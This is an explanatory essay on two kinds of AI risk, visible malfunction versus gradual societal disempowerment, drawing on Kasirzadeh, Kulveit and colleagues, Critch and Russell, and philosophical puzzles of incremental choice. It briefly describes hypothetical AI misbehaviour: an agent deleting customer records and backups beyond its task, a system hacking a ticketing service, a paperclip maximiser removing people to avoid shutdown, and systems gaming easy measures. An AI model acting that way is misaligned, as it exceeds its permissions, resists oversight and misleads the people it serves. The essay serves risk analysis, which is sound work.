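# Two kinds of AI risk: visible malfunction and gradual reshaping of society

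## What separates the two kinds of risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society in at least two ways. In a Type 1 risk, an AI system does something that its makers or users did not want, and people can recognise the result as a failure. In a Type 2 risk, AI systems do what people want and each new use looks like an improvement when people adopt it, but together these uses produce a society that the same people would have rejected at the outset. Research on the largest dangers has focused more on Type 1. Critch and Russell (2023) observed in *TASRA* that most of it concentrates on a single advanced system with the wrong goals.

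Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a company gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, access to its servers and asks it to free up storage. The agent deletes nine years of customer records and their backups. By evening, an engineer has found the command in the logs, and the company has cut off the agent's access and begun drafting a letter to its customers.

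Suppose a country hands three kinds of decision to AI over twenty years. Employers start using it to hire because it matches people to jobs better than their recruiters did. Banks then use it to lend to more people with fewer defaults. Later, ministries let it draft policy, and the drafts are clearer and cheaper than the old ones. Every system works well, but after twenty years the country has an arrangement that voters would have rejected in the first year. Hardly anyone can explain why one applicant got a job and another didn't, or why a rule reads as it does, and the officials who knew how to write laws have retired.

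### Four tests

The two kinds of risk differ in whether a system failed, whether the harm happened on a specific date, whether anyone objected at the time, and whether a repair would have prevented it.

The two kinds of risk differ in whether a system's mistakes produced the outcome. The company can point to the system that failed. The country's systems will certainly have made mistakes too, because they handle millions of applications, but the country would have ended up where it did even if no loan had been wrongly refused.

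The easiest difference to check is whether the harm has a date. The records existed on Tuesday morning and were gone by the afternoon. The country's changes also have dates, such as when the first bank switched or when the first bill that no official wrote appeared, but the harm didn't happen on any of them. Because its harm can be dated, a Type 1 event counts as an incident, a dated occurrence in which an identifiable system caused or nearly caused harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that one public database already holds over 1,000 incidents.

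Whether anyone objects is the least precise of the tests, because somebody objects to nearly every change. Recruiters who lost their jobs in the third year would have had a real grievance. But customers of the company whose records were deleted could complain about what the agent had just done to them, while a critic of the hiring software who worried about the country's future could only say where it might lead. For a Type 2 risk, the test is whether the people a step was meant to serve had reason to refuse it, given what they could see at the time. The employers were satisfied with the hiring software, and so were most applicants.

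The two kinds of risk require different remedies. Narrower permissions for the agent would have saved the records. A more accurate lending model would not have stopped the country's drift, and might have sped it up by giving the ministries another success to copy. A law that reserved a share of decisions for people, for example, could have stopped the drift, but it would have required deliberately giving up a benefit rather than fixing a fault.

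The tests sometimes give different results. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell use as an example, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. It is hard to name one algorithm that failed, but the harm happened on a known date, investors objected at once, and exchanges could halt trading. The crash belongs with Type 1 because nobody mistook it for an improvement, so the absence of a single failed system is not enough to define Type 2.

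### What counts as working

Everything above depends on what people intended. Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its makers or users intend. Human helpers sometimes fail at this by taking an instruction too literally. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about long-term risk, described the difficulty to one of them in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) as getting AI to do what people meant and not just what they explicitly told it. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken.

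That system might be running exactly as programmed. Grey and Segerie make the general point that a misaligned system can work as programmed and still pursue something its users never wanted. So "working as intended" in the definition of Type 2 means that the system does what its users want, not just that its software has no bugs. The banks wanted sound loans and got them. The lending system is aligned by any ordinary standard, and its good record is a reason to hand over the next decision.

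Either type of risk can cause small or large harms. Type 1 harms range from a lost spreadsheet to human extinction. For Type 2, the blog post *The two types of AI risk* gives the small example of a student who hands in a solution written by an AI system. The student saves a few hours and the solution may be excellent, but the student does not learn. The larger risk the post describes is that people, drawn by convenience and intimidated by machines that seem competent, may stop exercising agency over their own lives and society.

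### Where the labels come from

The labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" are not standard, and no origin for them in this sense has been found. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates 2022), from Gates's interviews with AI researchers (Gates 2022, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*), contains much of the idea behind Type 2 but not the term. *The two types of AI risk* makes a similar division but does not number the types.

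Numbered types in the literature refer to other things. *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, by Aliman, Elands and colleagues, classifies AI systems rather than harms. Type II systems are hypothetical ones that could act independently, intentionally and consciously, and could ask themselves what they might have done differently. Type I covers all other systems, including all the AI that existed when the paper was written. A Type I system could cause either of the harms described here, and the paper adds that superintelligence alone would not make a system Type II.

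In statistics, a type I error is a false alarm and a type II error is a failure to detect something real. The similarity to the names of the two AI risks is a coincidence, but it might help readers remember Type 2 risk as the kind a society is likely to miss.

Critch and Russell's numbering conflicts more awkwardly with the numbering here, because their Type 1 is close to this report's Type 2. They use a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that divides cases by yes-or-no questions so that the endpoints together cover every case. Their questions about accountability are whether a unified group created the technology and, if so, whether that group expected a major effect on society, expected harm, and intended harm. The answers give six types. Their Type 1 is diffusion of responsibility, where no person or organisation is primarily accountable, a possibility for which they cite Zwetsloot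 and Dafoe. This sort of risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, is often called structural risk.

The main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then software that does the managers' work, then robots and programs that do nearly all work. Goods become cheaper, quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Firms that insist on keeping human staff cannot match the prices of their automated rivals. In time the automated firms trade mostly with one another, need nothing from people, and use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The story clearly illustrates Type 2 up to the point where the firms stop needing people. The ending fits less well, because people would probably recognize exhausted water supplies as harm. By then, though,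 they depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot simply switch them off.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a better-known distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. It covers only existential risks, meaning outcomes that would end humanity or irreversibly reduce its potential to thrive, and sorts them by the path that leads to them.

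On the decisive path, an abrupt large-scale event does the damage. Her standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system is given the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires resources to make more paperclips, and removes people because they might switch it off. Nobody wanted this outcome and everyone would recognise it as a failure, so it is a Type 1 risk on the largest possible scale.

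On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh gives an example set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

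Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse in the blackout, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another and their governments, which makes order harder to restore. Each state is too busy with its own emergency to help organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

For most of the four questions, this story gives the same answers as a Type 1 risk, but for many events instead of one. Systems fail or criminals abuse them, and the break-ins and the blackout have dates and victims. Each step is harmful in itself, so people have reason to object when it happens, although surveillance leads some of them to keep their dissent private and the riots come only after the blackout. Only the question about repair has a different answer. Securing the household devices would have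 helped, but the other disruptions would have kept weakening society until something else set off the collapse.

The accumulative path and Type 2 overlap, but neither contains the other. The lost jobs in MISTER come partly from systems that do their work very well and even take over their own maintenance. A country that has handed its decisions to AI might also cope badly with a shock. But Type 2 can happen without a shock or collapse, and the country in the invented case could stay rich and calm for a century. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change fits Type 2 rather better than her scenario does, because each coal fire did warm a house, and the harm came from all the fires together.

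Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since most of it did. The case for Type 2 does not depend on this dispute, because a lasting loss of control can be bad even without a collapse.

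### How the other divisions cut

Grey and Segerie sort risks by what is primarily responsible: people who use AI to do harm (misuse), the AI system itself (misalignment), or the way AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems (systemic risk). They say systemic risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly, which brings the category close to Type 2. The category is broader than Type 2, however, because it also includes cascading failures across connected infrastructure, which are sudden and easy to see. Grey and Segerie also warn that many documented risks do not fit cleanly into one category.

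*The two types of AI risk* separates manageable risks, such as bias and fake content, from "higher order" risks that do not belong to any single application. It puts existential risk in the second group but calls that risk purely hypothetical. A paperclip maximiser would therefore be in the same group as the slow surrender of human agency, although the two are opposites by the four tests.

The table runs the two invented cases through each scheme.

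| Division | What it sorts by | The deleted records | The twenty-year handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 and Type 2 risk | Whether the harm comes from a recognisable failure | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| Decisive and accumulative (Kasirzadeh) | The path to an existential catastrophe | Neither alone; at most one small disruption among many | Neither, unless it weakens society and ends in collapse |
| Misuse, misalignment and systemic (Grey and Segerie) | What bears primary responsibility | Misalignment | Systemic |
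| Six types (Critch and Russell) | Who created the technology, and what they expected and intended | Outside the scheme, which covers harm to whole societies | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Manageable and higher-order (*The two types of AI risk*) | Whether the risk belongs to a single application | Manageable | Higher-order |
| Type I and Type II systems (Aliman and colleagues) | Whether the system can act intentionally and consciously | Type I | Type I |

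### Misuse and the seizure of power

Deliberate misuse fits neither type neatly. If a criminal asks an AI system for malware and gets it, the user sees no failure, and the system may have functioned exactly as designed, as Grey and Segerie say of misuse in general. The misuse is not Type 2 either, because the victims never saw it as an improvement. If the developer had trained the system to refuse such requests, the system did something its developer did not want, which is an ordinary Type 1 failure from the developer's side. But an army that builds and fires an autonomous weapon is both developer and user, and it gets what it wanted, so neither side sees a Type 1 failure. Critch and Russell give criminal weaponisation and weaponisation by states their own categories.

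An AI-assisted seizure of power can look like either type, depending on how it happens. A coup by obedient machines would happen on a specific date and many people would object to it, but nothing would have malfunctioned. A patient leader could instead encourage one useful automation after another, until the officials and soldiers who might have refused an order were no longer in their posts. The public would see each step as an improvement, as in Type 2, but the leader would have planned the outcome from the start, whereas Type 2 can happen without anyone planning it.

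In practice, the two dangers may make each other worse. Duvenaud told Gates that he worried about runaway governments as well as runaway machines, and that AI would make control easier. He thought incompetence had so far saved people from such governments, because things eventually broke down. Competent administration would remove that protection, whoever was in charge.

### Why human-level AI matters

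Human-level AI means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, and so can replace them instead of only assisting them. In *Interview with cvgig*, Gates used a stronger definition, a system with the cognitive capacities to replace all current jobs, "whether or not we choose to have those jobs replaced". The last clause matters for Type 2 because even when AI is capable of replacing people, it is people who hand things over to it, one decision at a time. Human-level AI greatly increases the number of decisions where handing over is the sensible choice.

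Type 2 risk does not strictly require AI this capable. The student with the borrowed solution shows that a modest tool can cause it on a small scale. But as long as AI only assists, somebody in the bank still understands lending, and the bank has to pay that person and sometimes listen to them. If the arrangement turns out badly, the bank still has people with the skill to run things differently. If AI replaces those people, the bank loses both their skill and its reason to listen to them.

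Duvenaud explained the second point to Gates in terms of usefulness. Civilisation currently needs people to run it, he said, and even a street cleaner contributes. He expected a huge economic incentive to take humans out of the loop, since they are messy and unreliable, and he thought people were right to fear losing all power once they stopped being useful. This loss of influence, in which no one seizes power, has since become known as gradual disempowerment. The step from uselessness to powerlessness needs the most scrutiny. Governments eagerly court pensioners, who do little paid work, so usefulness at work cannot be the only source of influence. But pensioners' votes and pensions depend on institutions that working people still run.

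Even the people Gates interviewed disagreed about timing. In March 2022, the anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* put general AI at least fifty years away and doubted that AI would fundamentally change how people treat one another. Gates's example of a surprisingly capable system at the time was the language model GPT-3. In February 2022, Duvenaud guessed that within five to ten years expensive systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people, though he said it might take ten or twenty years longer.

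Duvenaud also described the society he expected in fifty years or more. Most people would be economically marginal. Many would stay in their rooms with excellent video games and better drugs, while a small minority would still go out, raise families and organise things. When Gates asked how good this future was, Duvenaud called it "pretty optimistic", saying that so many jobs today are terrible.

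## How can every step be good and the result bad?

With Type 2 risk, people can benefit each time they hand a task to AI and still end up worse off. This seems contradictory, because many improvements should add up to a large one, but it can happen in at least three ways. The harms of a step may fall mostly on other people, a step may bring everyone closer to a threshold that nobody can see, or people may compare each situation only with the one just before it.

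The steps are good in some of these cases and only seem good in others. A step seems good if the people who choose it can see more benefit than harm. It is good if it leaves people as a whole better off than they would have been without it.

### Costs that fall on others

A hypothetical industry has 100 firms, each deciding whether to delegate its main decisions to AI. A firm that delegates gains $3 million, but its delegation also costs every firm, itself included, $50,000, perhaps because fewer people learn the trade and all the firms recruit from the same pool.

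When a firm delegates, it gains 3, and every firm, including itself, loses 0.05. Delegating therefore leaves a firm 2.95 better off whatever the others do, so all 100 firms delegate. Each firm then gains 3 but loses 100 times 0.05, or 5, for a net loss of 2.

The first firm was right to expect a gain of 2.95, and no later firm miscalculated either. But the first step cost the other 99 firms 4.95 between them, so it left the industry 2 worse off, and every later step took away another 2. Each step only seemed good because the firm that chose it bore just a hundredth of the loss it caused.

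The firms would find this hard to notice. Until 60 of them have delegated, those that have done so are still better off than when they started, and they can see this in their accounts. The firms that hold out are losing money, but each one's best option is to delegate too. Even once all 100 have delegated, no firm wants to take its decisions back alone, because it would fall from minus 2 to minus 4.95. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

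Whether delegation by everyone does harm depends on the size of the shared cost. If each delegation cost every firm 0.02 instead of 0.05, the firms would behave the same way but all end at plus 1. Firms delegate and all end up worse off only when the cost is between 0.03 and 3. Below that range, delegation by everyone benefits everyone, and above it no firm would delegate. With a million firms instead of 100, the lower limit drops to 0.000003. A large enough group can therefore harm itself through costs that no member could detect, and a firm that watches only its own accounts can't tell whether delegation by everyone is helping or harming it.

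### Competition

When developers compete hard and safety slows them down, they have a reason to cut corners on it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, extends this reasoning to any human value whose protection reduces performance. He suggests that global competition may already have eroded privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

Suppose instead that delegation creates no new wealth and only wins customers. A firm that delegates takes business worth a total of 3 from its 99 rivals, in equal shares, and gives up something it valued at 1, such as dealing with its customers in person. Delegating leaves it 2 better off whatever the rivals do. Once all the firms have delegated, each has won 3 and lost 3, so each is 1 worse off than if none had delegated.

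Competition often protects values. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. Privacy is a doubtful example of competition eroding a value, since governments, which face little direct competition, have done much of the damage, and many people willingly gave up their privacy for cheaper services. One could conclude that the real problem is harm to outsiders rather than competition itself.

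Dafoe answers that he meant safety for the developer, and perhaps for the world, not for a customer choosing a product. Competition rewards safety that helps a company win, so the safety at risk is the kind that doesn't. He adds that a race inherently harms others, because anything that raises one contestant's chance of winning lowers everyone else's. This answer makes his claim narrower but easier to believe. It also implies that the pressure varies, since a contestant far ahead or far behind gains little from extra effort and can keep values that would put it at a disadvantage in a close race.

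### A hidden threshold

As before, a firm gains 3 by delegating, but now suppose that delegation does no harm until a certain number of firms have done it. At that point too few people can still run the business by hand, every firm loses 5 in the first serious outage, and firms that have not yet delegated can no longer gain by it. Nobody knows the critical number, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100.

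After k firms have delegated safely, the threshold must be one of the remaining 100 − k numbers, so the next firm has a 1/(100 − k) chance of crossing it. Its own expected loss is 5/(100 − k), and the expected loss to all firms combined is 500/(100 − k).

| Firms that have delegated safely | Chance that the next firm crosses | Its own expected loss | Expected loss to all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
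| 0 | 1% | 0.05 | 5 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.50 | 50 |
| 98 | 50% | 2.50 | 250 |
| 99 | 100% | 5.00 | 500 |

Each firm compares its gain of 3 with its own expected loss. That loss stays below 3 until 99 firms have delegated, so only the last firm would refuse, and by then there is a 99% chance that the industry has already crossed the threshold. A planner acting for all the firms would not start, because the expected loss to everyone is already 5 at the first step, which exceeds the gain of 3.

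The planner's refusal depends on the rule that delegation brings no gain after the crossing. If latecomers could still gain 3, a planner would let 17 firms delegate and then stop, because a crossing would at least free the remaining firms to delegate without further loss.

Suppose the threshold turns out to be 40. Then the first 39 delegations were good in that they earned 117 and hurt nobody, and an industry that stopped there would have kept all of it. But they were bad bets on everyone's behalf from the start, just as running a red light is a bad bet even when the driver saves a minute and hits nobody.

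A good record is also less reassuring than one might expect. Suppose the firms start out thinking there is an even chance that no threshold exists. After 98 safe delegations, they should be 98% sure that none does. But the chance that the next step crosses one has risen from 0.5% to almost 1%, because any threshold must now be at one of the last two numbers.

The same problem can arise even if the risk of each step stays constant. In 2012 the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, considered the case where each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of setting off a cancer. The pleasure and the risk are then the same each time, so a smoker who had good reason to light the first cigarette has equally good reason to light the ten-thousandth, by which time cancer may be almost certain. They argue that under standard theories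 of rational choice, the only rational options for a smoker with stable preferences are never to smoke or always to smoke. They find this hard to accept, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly sensible. They make the same point about parents who skip the child seat on a short trip.

### Comparing only with the step before

The firms in these examples either ignored harm to others or lacked information, but someone who bears all the harm himself and knows all the facts can still go wrong. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting adds so little current that he cannot feel the difference from the one before. Once a week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never move down. He can try all the settings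 before he decides, so he knows how the highest one feels.

Every week the choice looks easy, because he is offered $10,000 for a change he can't feel. If he accepts every time, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Because his preferences are circular, he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses "dynamic choice problem" as the general term for a series of choices that serves someone badly although each one seems to serve him well.

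A country could be in the same position even if all its citizens agreed and their standards never shifted. Each year they would compare the new arrangement with last year's and find it cheaper and otherwise much the same, but nobody would ask them to choose between the first year's arrangement and the twentieth's.

Philosophers disagree about whether each turn of the dial is good or only seems so. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out the orthodox answer. The first few settings leave the man better off than he was at 0, and the last leaves him worse off, so his well-being must peak somewhere in between. Beyond the peak, each turn seems good but adds more pain than the money is worth. Economists reason about pollution in the same way. Society gains by allowing some pollution, up to the point where another unit would do more harm than good.

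Anyone who gives this answer has to explain how a turn can make the man worse off when he feels no difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a solution from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who propose that he try the settings many times and describe each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. So the difference is real but too small to notice in any single comparison. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the setting on other occasions. They also think the puzzle remains even if each turn makes the pain very slightly worse, because $10,000 or more might still seem well worth it.

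Quinn advised picking a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar plan, arguing that a man who passes his chosen point can expect to continue to the end and regret it. White (2015) objects in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that this explains too little, because a man who drifted up to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no resolution but has surely made a mistake. White proposes to judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start, whether or not he made them. This approach suits societies fairly well, since few of them ever adopt a plan for how much to delegate.

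Tenenbaum and Raffman do not think a sensible person needs a plan. Someone who meant to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 has more money and can't feel the difference in pain, so it is hard to call her irrational. They compare her aim of a life fairly free of pain with the aim of writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and on any afternoon the writer might prefer to read another newspaper article, but if she gives in every time, she will never finish. Because of her larger aim, she may work even when reading looks better, and must do so often enough to finish. Likewise, the wearer of the device may refuse the money at any reasonable point, and must refuse it before the pain ruins her life. If she never does, the whole series is irrational although no single turn of the dial is, which they call "top-down irrationality".

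This account also explains why the same offer can be harmless on its own. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 to take one injection that will worsen it imperceptibly. He should accept if no further offers will follow. By the same reasoning, a ministry may be right to accept one AI system if no others will follow. A critic can object to the twentieth system even if it has no flaw that the first lacked.

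Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the orthodox view by comparing the puzzle with the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet five grains are not a heap. The principle that one grain never matters must therefore fail somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Elson thinks the same is true of the dial. In his illustration, each setting adds 5 units of value in money and increases the harm from the pain by about a third. The net value peaks at setting 10, and at setting 16 the man is worse off than at the start. Real preferences are less exact, so the peak becomes a blurred region, and a sensible person stops somewhere inside it. Elson admits that truly imperceptible increases in pain remain a difficulty for every theory.

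His reply works if pain and money combine into a single total, because a total that rises and then falls must start falling at some step. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that people's larger aims always combine in that way. The dispute makes less practical difference than it might seem to a country deciding how much to delegate, because both sides agree that delegating everything is a mistake and neither can tell the country exactly which handover to refuse.

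Budolfson doubts that the man could recognise the best setting even when the dial was on it. He can try each level of pain for an hour or a day, but he can't know from that what it is like to live with it for years, or what the money will be worth to him by then. He learns these things only gradually, after he has moved up the dial.

### The railway at Ithaca

The economist Alfred Kahn found this sort of problem in ordinary markets. His 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* describes how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. The trains ran in all weather, in busy and quiet seasons, and were the only reliable way in and out of town. But travellers could reasonably drive or fly on fine days, and enough of them did that the trains no longer covered their costs. When the service closed, travellers also lost it for the days when the weather was bad.

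Kahn illustrated the general point with 100 consumers who each choose some option x. Their combined choices in the market produce 100x, an outcome they might have voted against if anyone had asked them. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts in which [the consumer] exercises his sovereignty" (quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016).

All the mechanisms described so far operated in Ithaca. Each traveller who drove took a little revenue from a railway that other people relied on. At some point the revenue fell too low to keep the trains running, and no traveller could have known which car trip would bring it that low. None of them ever had to compare a town with a railway to one without. They might have paid a yearly fee to keep the trains available as a backup, but the railway sold only individual journeys.

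Kahn argued only that the townspeople's separate trips could not settle whether the closure was a mistake. If they would have refused to pay the full cost of preventing it, the market gave them what they wanted. An unsigned Living Economics summary of his essay adds that only a government can put the large decision to voters, and that governments often fail to offer the right one because of lobbying or lack of foresight.

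### When the argument fails

These models show that a bad outcome is possible, but their assumptions do not always hold. The 100 firms that harm one another would all prefer to stay where they started, so each has a reason to sign an agreement not to delegate. If one company owned all 100, it would bear all the harm, so it would need no agreement.

An unenforced promise among separate firms is worth little, because any firm that breaks it gains 2.95. But the agreement does not have to include every firm. If 61 firms hold back while the other 39 delegate, the 61 end at minus 1.95, slightly better than the minus 2 they would get if everyone delegated. The 39 that delegate end at plus 1.05, so every firm would rather be one of them.

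A tax could achieve the same thing. Each delegation costs the other firms 4.95, and a firm that had to pay a tax of that amount would not delegate for a gain of 3. A firm that stood to gain 8 would still delegate, and it should, because its gain is larger than the total harm of 5. In that respect a tax is better than a ban, if somebody can measure the harm.

Firms that know where the threshold is can avoid the danger without any agreement. If they know it is at 40, the fortieth firm can see that it would lose 5 to gain 3, so it stops. The 39 firms before it keep their combined gain of 117. This works only because the firm's own loss is larger than its gain. If crossing the threshold made each firm lose 2 instead of 5, the fortieth firm would knowingly go ahead, and the industry would lose 200.

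Being able to reverse a step changes Quinn's case most. A man who could turn the dial back down would turn it up until he regretted it, then return to a setting he liked. Firms facing a hidden threshold could do something similar if undoing the last delegation also undid the damage. In the industry where each delegation takes 0.05 from everyone, being able to go back doesn't help a firm that does so alone. At least 61 of the 100 firms would have to go back together to be better off, so they would need the same kind of enforceable agreement that could have stopped them from delegating.

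## How could human-level AI reshape society without any system failing?

In the earlier examples, the 100 firms harmed one another each time they delegated, but the examples did not explain where that harm might come from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes an answer for a whole society. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without people's work, taxes, consent and attention. When AI takes over a job, whoever handed it over gets it done better or more cheaply, but people in general lose a little of the influence they had from being needed.

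People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because a factory stops if its workers stay at home. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook this unintended influence because every society has had it. Their claim is also hard to test, since there is no example of a society that lost this influence. They argue from incentives and use history as a partial guide.

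Kulveit and colleagues draw on a history in which states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, sometimes within a few years of seeming decent. But those states still relied on people, who kept some influence, and Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Such a collapse can take a long time, though. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. So being needed by the state has protected people less reliably than the argument suggests, although it may still be better than no protection.

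### The economy

Employers pay, train and look after their workers because they need the work. AI that does the same work for less removes that reason. Companies also need customers, but most customers pay with their wages, which they lose if AI replaces them.

People could lose influence over the economy even while getting richer. Suppose households receive $60 billion in a $100 billion economy and spend all of it. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and households receive $120 billion in wages and public payments. If prices stay the same, households can buy twice as much, but their spending accounts for 12% of the economy instead of 60%. Companies would then decide what to make based mainly on demand from other buyers, such as automated companies that need chips and electricity.

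*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of gradual disempowerment with a harsher sequence, in which AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Poverty on that scale would be hard to miss. The argument about influence does not depend on such poverty, at least at first. Even if a government prevented it with generous payments, people would still have a small share of the spending.

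### The state

A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, because it loses revenue when they fall ill, strike or emigrate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Governments have also always needed officials to carry out their decisions and soldiers or police to enforce them. Some of those people refuse, and automation would make the state less dependent on them.

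The closest real comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Many of them are autocracies, which supports the idea that a government's source of money affects how it treats people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in that source. Norway still needs its people to staff its ministries and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed their labor.

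### Culture

The same argument is harder to apply to culture. A song, a newspaper or a religion lasts only if people make it, pass it on and give it their time. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in artistic creation and even in companionship. Today, people who want company have to be tolerable enough that others will spend time with them. An AI companion does not require this, so its users may be happier in the short term but have less reason to tolerate other people.

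If AI produces most of what people read and hear, ideas no longer have to pass through many human writers, editors and friends who might object to them or have to live with the results. But as long as people are the audience, whoever produces culture still has a reason to please them. It is uncertain how much influence over culture people would lose, and critics made similar complaints about television. For now, this claim has less support than the ones about wages and taxes.

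### How the defences fail together

A society that noticed one of these changes would normally resist it through its other institutions. Workers who had lost bargaining power could vote for a tax on automation, and citizens whose government ignored them could strike or organise through the press.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over one part of society, it becomes harder for them to keep influence over the others. Companies that replace their workers with AI grow richer and can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow richer still. Even a successful tax on automation might backfire, because the government would come to depend on the revenue and have a reason to let automation continue. A general strike by people who no longer do essential work would stop very little. AI could also give governments far more power over what people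 believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

This part of the case relies on examples of how one institution could weaken another. But the opposite can also happen. A government alarmed by unemployment might restrict companies long before they were rich enough to prevent it. Which effect prevails depends on their size and timing, which can't be determined from examples.

The final step, from lost influence to the end of humanity, is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues say permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish. But an economy with no use for people would not necessarily take their farmland, and a very rich one could feed them at little cost. The argument needs some further pressure, such as competition in which anyone who spends land and energy on people falls behind.

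None of these links requires a faulty AI system, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew had already argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that AI can reduce people's control over their lives while doing what those people intend.

### Why replacement matters more than assistance

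AI that only assists people can increase their influence. Suppose an engineer approves ten bridges a month as safe to open. With AI reading the sensor data, she approves 100. If she walks out, 100 bridges a month stay closed instead of ten, so her employer has more reason to keep her happy. Once AI can also give the approval, she loses that influence because the bridges can open without her.

Her influence rises until just before she loses it. So if wages rise while AI assists people, that would not show that people will keep their influence once AI can replace them.

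It also makes the argument depend on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while the engineer's approval was still necessary, she would keep her stronger position. The incentives described above explain what people would do with AI that could replace them, but the argument assumes that such AI will arrive, and that assumption needs separate support.

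AI assistance can still do harm by giving people less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own circumstances. When people make an effort to learn for themselves, they also add to the shared knowledge. AI agents that supply good answers give each person less reason to make that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks.

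According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall in this model. Very accurate AI leaves them worse off, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice, and the decline can reach a tipping point. The result depends on general knowledge needing continued human effort, and it might not hold if AI could replenish that knowledge itself.

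### Getting what can be measured

The researcher Paul Christiano described another route in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. One part of the essay is about a slow loss of control, which is close to Type 2, and the other is about a sudden breakdown.

The argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with goals that have quick, countable results. For example, police get better at reducing reported crime faster than they get better at preventing crime.

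At first, improving the measure also advances the goal. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported burglaries will probably prevent some burglaries. Later, discouraging reports may be easier than catching the remaining thieves. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and to respond with better measures and rules against manipulation. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to design those corrections too, and that AI also works towards something easy to measure.

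He doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time. Critics would find it hard to prove that the automated institutions served worse ends than lobbyists and corrupt officials already do. Any states that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

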